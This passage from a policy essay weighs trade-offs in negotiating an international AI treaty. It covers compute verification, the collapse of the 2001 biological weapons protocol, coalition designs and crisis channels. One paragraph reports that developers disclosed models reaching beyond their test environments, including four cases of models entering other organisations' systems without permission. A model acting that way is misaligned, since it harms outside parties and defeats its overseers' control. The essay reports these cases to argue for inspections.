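Some of that work is encouraging. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test of a monitoring system that used a sensor on the power supply of one AI chip. After learning the patterns of permitted work, the system flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recorded stretches of forbidden training, including training that the operator had tried to disguise. But if the original recordings of permitted work were unreliable, the system could miss forbidden training without any sign of a fault. A data centre also has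 thousands of chips, and a government with much more to gain might try harder to deceive the sensor.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a data centre in a way that rival governments could both trust. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on a smaller problem first, by checking where exported American chips end up.

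Finding hidden chips may be harder than monitoring known ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to fail as dangerous AI needs less computing power. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find sites with roughly 10,000 leading chips, but the MIRI draft would require monitoring any group of more than 16.

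Research is even harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight leading chips to work out about half of the new methods in two well-known models. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. He lists 28 other ways to check on research, from whistleblower rewards to auditors inside companies, and notes that perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute significantly. Having so few people to monitor makes checking easier, as long as people do most of the research.

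The current state of the technology is a reason not to make the concession on Article 7. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for missing technical tools. The AI power is therefore asking the chair to give up inspection, which is already usable, for a promise that might depend on methods that don't work yet. She could offer to replace inspectors with sensors once the sensors have passed agreed tests.

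### The protocol that the United States rejected anyway

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no verification measures. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. By 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and full of bracketed, disputed wording. The chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, wrote a compromise and presented it that March. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reports that the next session ended with applause.

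Tóth had gone some way to meet American concerns. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, acknowledged that the text often reflected American views, included several American demands on biodefence and contained safeguards for business secrets. He still rejected it, saying in the full statement, published in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), that his government could not support the text "even with changes".

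Mahley's two main objections were that routine visits had almost no chance of catching a guilty laboratory and that they could expose secrets at an innocent one. Making inspections stronger or weaker to meet one objection would have made the other worse. He also complained that exclusions from the declarations would let a cheat hide its work, yet argued that the declarations gave biodefence programmes too little protection. With another delegation wanting to delete the references to business secrets altogether, Tóth had very little room to satisfy everyone.

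Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that, according to an official close to the talks, the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol. The Bush administration had found 37 problems with it. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have "embraced" it. If she was right, the concessions may have failed because the decision fell to Bush rather than Clinton.

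Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US decision to reject the protocol a huge mistake. But the other governments had decided not to go ahead without the US, or "do a Kyoto", as Rissanen (2001) puts it in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*. They had softened the text for the US, and when the US rejected it, they abandoned it too. The session ended without even an agreed report.

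Mahley had a serious technical argument. He said that inspections suit chemical weapons, because the key ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants, but not biological weapons, because almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Training a frontier model today is more like the chemical case, because it takes a large building full of specialised chips. Small AI experiments are more like the biological case. One reason to set up inspections early is that, as training needs less computing power, more of AI will move into the category where Mahley thought inspections were hopeless.

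### How long there is to tighten

A weak treaty can still be the right choice if it soon becomes a strong one. Over ten years in the five-developer example, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 77 percent with a strong coalition that leaves out the fifth developer, and 92 percent with a weak treaty that never changes. If the weak treaty becomes strong for all five developers after two years, the chance is 60 percent. These figures are high because the example's invented yearly risks are high. Starting with the weak treaty carries less risk than the strong coalition as long as members tighten the treaty within about four and a half years.

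The Montreal Protocol's members were quick enough by that measure, but the acid rain convention's were not.

AI will also change while members wait. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI model can complete in about half of its attempts. METR (2026) reports that this time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and recent progress seems to have been faster. The table shows what a seven-month doubling time would mean over the course of some negotiations.

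| Step | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Paris climate agreement, from adoption to taking effect | 11 months | 3 times |
| Council of Europe AI convention, from opening for signature to December 2026, still not in force | 27 months | 14 times |
| Montreal Protocol, from first text to first tightening | About 3 years | 35 times |
| Acid rain convention, from signature to first sulphur cuts | 6 years | About 1,250 times |
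| Biological weapons protocol, from start of talks to collapse | 6.5 years | About 2,300 times |

These are extrapolations, and the bottom rows are not reliable forecasts. METR had also timed real people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and the upper limit of its estimate for one recent model was 2.3 times the central figure. But an error of that size would not change the conclusion that a rule negotiators wrote for models that do an hour's work could, by its first revision, apply to models that do most of a week's work.

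Leaving a treaty can also take too long. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an outsider that obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that members be able to leave after four months' notice. Most of the 86 agreements in one comparison require longer notice. With a one-year notice period, as in the Paris agreement, a rival could overtake a member that was still bound by the limits. But a short notice period also lets the AI power leave as easily as it joined.

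Barnett thinks governments that acted late could still overcome company lobbying or a rival's refusal to admit inspectors, but would find it almost impossible to undo better training methods or the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The files for a leading open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, so no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett works for MIRI and favours early limits, but the point about copying doesn't depend on his other views.

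His list suggests which concessions the chair can hope to recover. The chair can leave a missing committee seat for inspectors until the next meeting, but can't wait until then to deal with a five-year delay that permits the release of a dangerous model.

Supporters of the trade can reply that governments move quickly once they are frightened. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A weak treaty might then be useful because its members would already have a forum and a draft. However, the crisis would have to be alarming enough to make governments change policy but mild enough to leave them time to do so. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it.

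The chair could reduce the problem by writing the tightening into the treaty. Article 7 might start with the softer wording and switch to the strict wording after two years unless the members agreed to stop the change. A government that wanted to keep the softer wording would then have to persuade the others, just as no single power could lift the Iraq sanctions on its own.

### Whether signatures bind developers

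The AI power could sign Article 7 even if no law makes its companies admit inspectors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks companies to set up internal controls, have a separate team check them, hire an outside auditor and report to a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal duties.

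Reporting has the same gap. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous abilities. They also report that the US government's testing body has $15 million a year and Britain's almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers one.

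China has more binding rules, but they mostly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. A company that only publishes a model for others to download may not count as offering a service. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a right to follow a model through its development.

This is a good reply because governments can bind companies when they choose to, as the American suspension of Anthropic's models showed. The Chinese government also has broad power over its technology companies. The chair can test this premise by asking the AI power to pass the necessary law before the softer wording takes effect.

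Even a law may not be enough if a company cannot control its own systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. A developer can sincerely accept a rule and still break it by accident, so the other members would need inspections even if they trusted every company.

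### Beginning with two countries

If the trade usually fails, the chair needs something else to offer. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would make an agreement first, and other states would then be invited to join it. These two would form the first executive council, which could change the limits without convening every member. Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips, and the two governments could also rely on their own intelligence. Members would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to stop, and the draft allows for harsher action to disrupt a project if those measures failed.

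In the five-developer example, this approach is based on where the developers are rather than on how many governments have signed. If all five are in the two countries, a strict agreement between those countries gives 4.9 percent, and they don't have to weaken it for governments that train no frontier models.

A coalition of only the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. MIRI also argues that a coalition could succeed without universal membership if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them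 and access to cloud computing.

Underdal's law still applies, and neither government is willing now. Scher and colleagues admit the political will does not exist. They also admit their plan would give up the American lead and some useful AI, could leak secrets and might help authoritarian governments. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to keep that lead. A leader demands more in return for joining when it is more likely to win, so the United States may demand a lot.

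In response, MIRI suggests building up in stages, starting with sharing information. In *The Coalition* (2025), it also compares the plan to military alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. This comparison assumes that the governments will come to see AI as such a threat. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept intrusive nuclear inspections despite deeply distrusting each other.

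This approach suits dangers from the largest training projects, such as losing control of a superintelligent system. It is much less suited to fraud or discrimination, which people can cause with small models in any country.

### A coalition of middle powers

Countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea cannot build the strongest models but would suffer from a disaster that others caused. Some campaigners want them to act first. Under one proposal, a treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders, then escalate to sanctions against any country that pursued the most dangerous research. As more countries joined, staying out would become more damaging, until even the United States or China might prefer to join.

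The coalition might start with none of the five developers, in which case the yearly risk would stay at 41 percent unless the pressure worked. The middle powers have some leverage. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and two of the three suppliers of the necessary memory are South Korean. These companies could do more to slow a frontier developer than a hundred countries without chips could by signing.

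However, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands also depend on the United States for their security. The American government could press them one at a time, and the tax exemption it won in 2026 suggests that threats of retaliation can work. The coalition would also weaken as AI improved, because a government that believed it was about to win the race might endure almost any embargo.

Forethought, a research group, recommends almost the opposite. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks middle powers should help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guarantees about their own future. This plan may be more realistic about power, but it speeds up American development, and the guarantees would come from a government that could soon stop needing its partners. It would also do little for anyone whose main worry is the technology itself rather than who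 owns it.

A more modest version of the trade looks less likely to fail. Brookings notes that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, so middle powers cannot compete on spending. It suggests they focus on critical and regulated uses, where security and reliability matter more than price. A group of countries could require outside tests for any AI system used in their hospitals, banks or power grids. This would protect their people from a lot of ordinary harm, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model for its own use.

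### A weak agreement for emergencies

A chair who can get only weak terms could accept them for a narrower purpose, such as helping governments talk in a crisis. The incident channel between the United States and China is an example. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before something goes wrong, even without a formal agreement. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models by November.

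This kind of agreement doesn't require giving up any principle if it leaves stricter proposals alone. It is useful for accidents that governments might mistake for attacks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an AI system that accidentally shuts down a hospital.

The channel works only if there are incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. So even the weak agreement needs a firm duty for companies to report, and a chair should not trade that away to make the text easier to accept.

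Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, refusing a channel in the hope of getting inspections would produce neither. The danger is that governments will present the channel as a safety treaty and seek nothing further. The chair could put the channel in a separate text and keep Article 7 open for the forty to sign.

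### Harms that add up

Many harms from AI build up gradually, much as pollution does. If AI fraud costs people €10 billion a year, a rule that prevents half of it saves €5 billion even if other countries do nothing. The ten-country model, in which modest terms can achieve more than strict ones, fits such harms fairly well. It may also fit discriminatory hiring software and the electricity that data centres use.

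With fraud, members can also use yearly losses to see whether the weak rule is working, and governments could cite the figures to argue for stricter terms. A rare catastrophe provides much less evidence. In the five-developer example, the chance of three years in a row without a disaster would be 65 percent under the strong coalition and 46 percent under the weak treaty. Such a run would therefore be little evidence of which kind of treaty the members had, although many of them would probably take it as proof that the concession had been safe.
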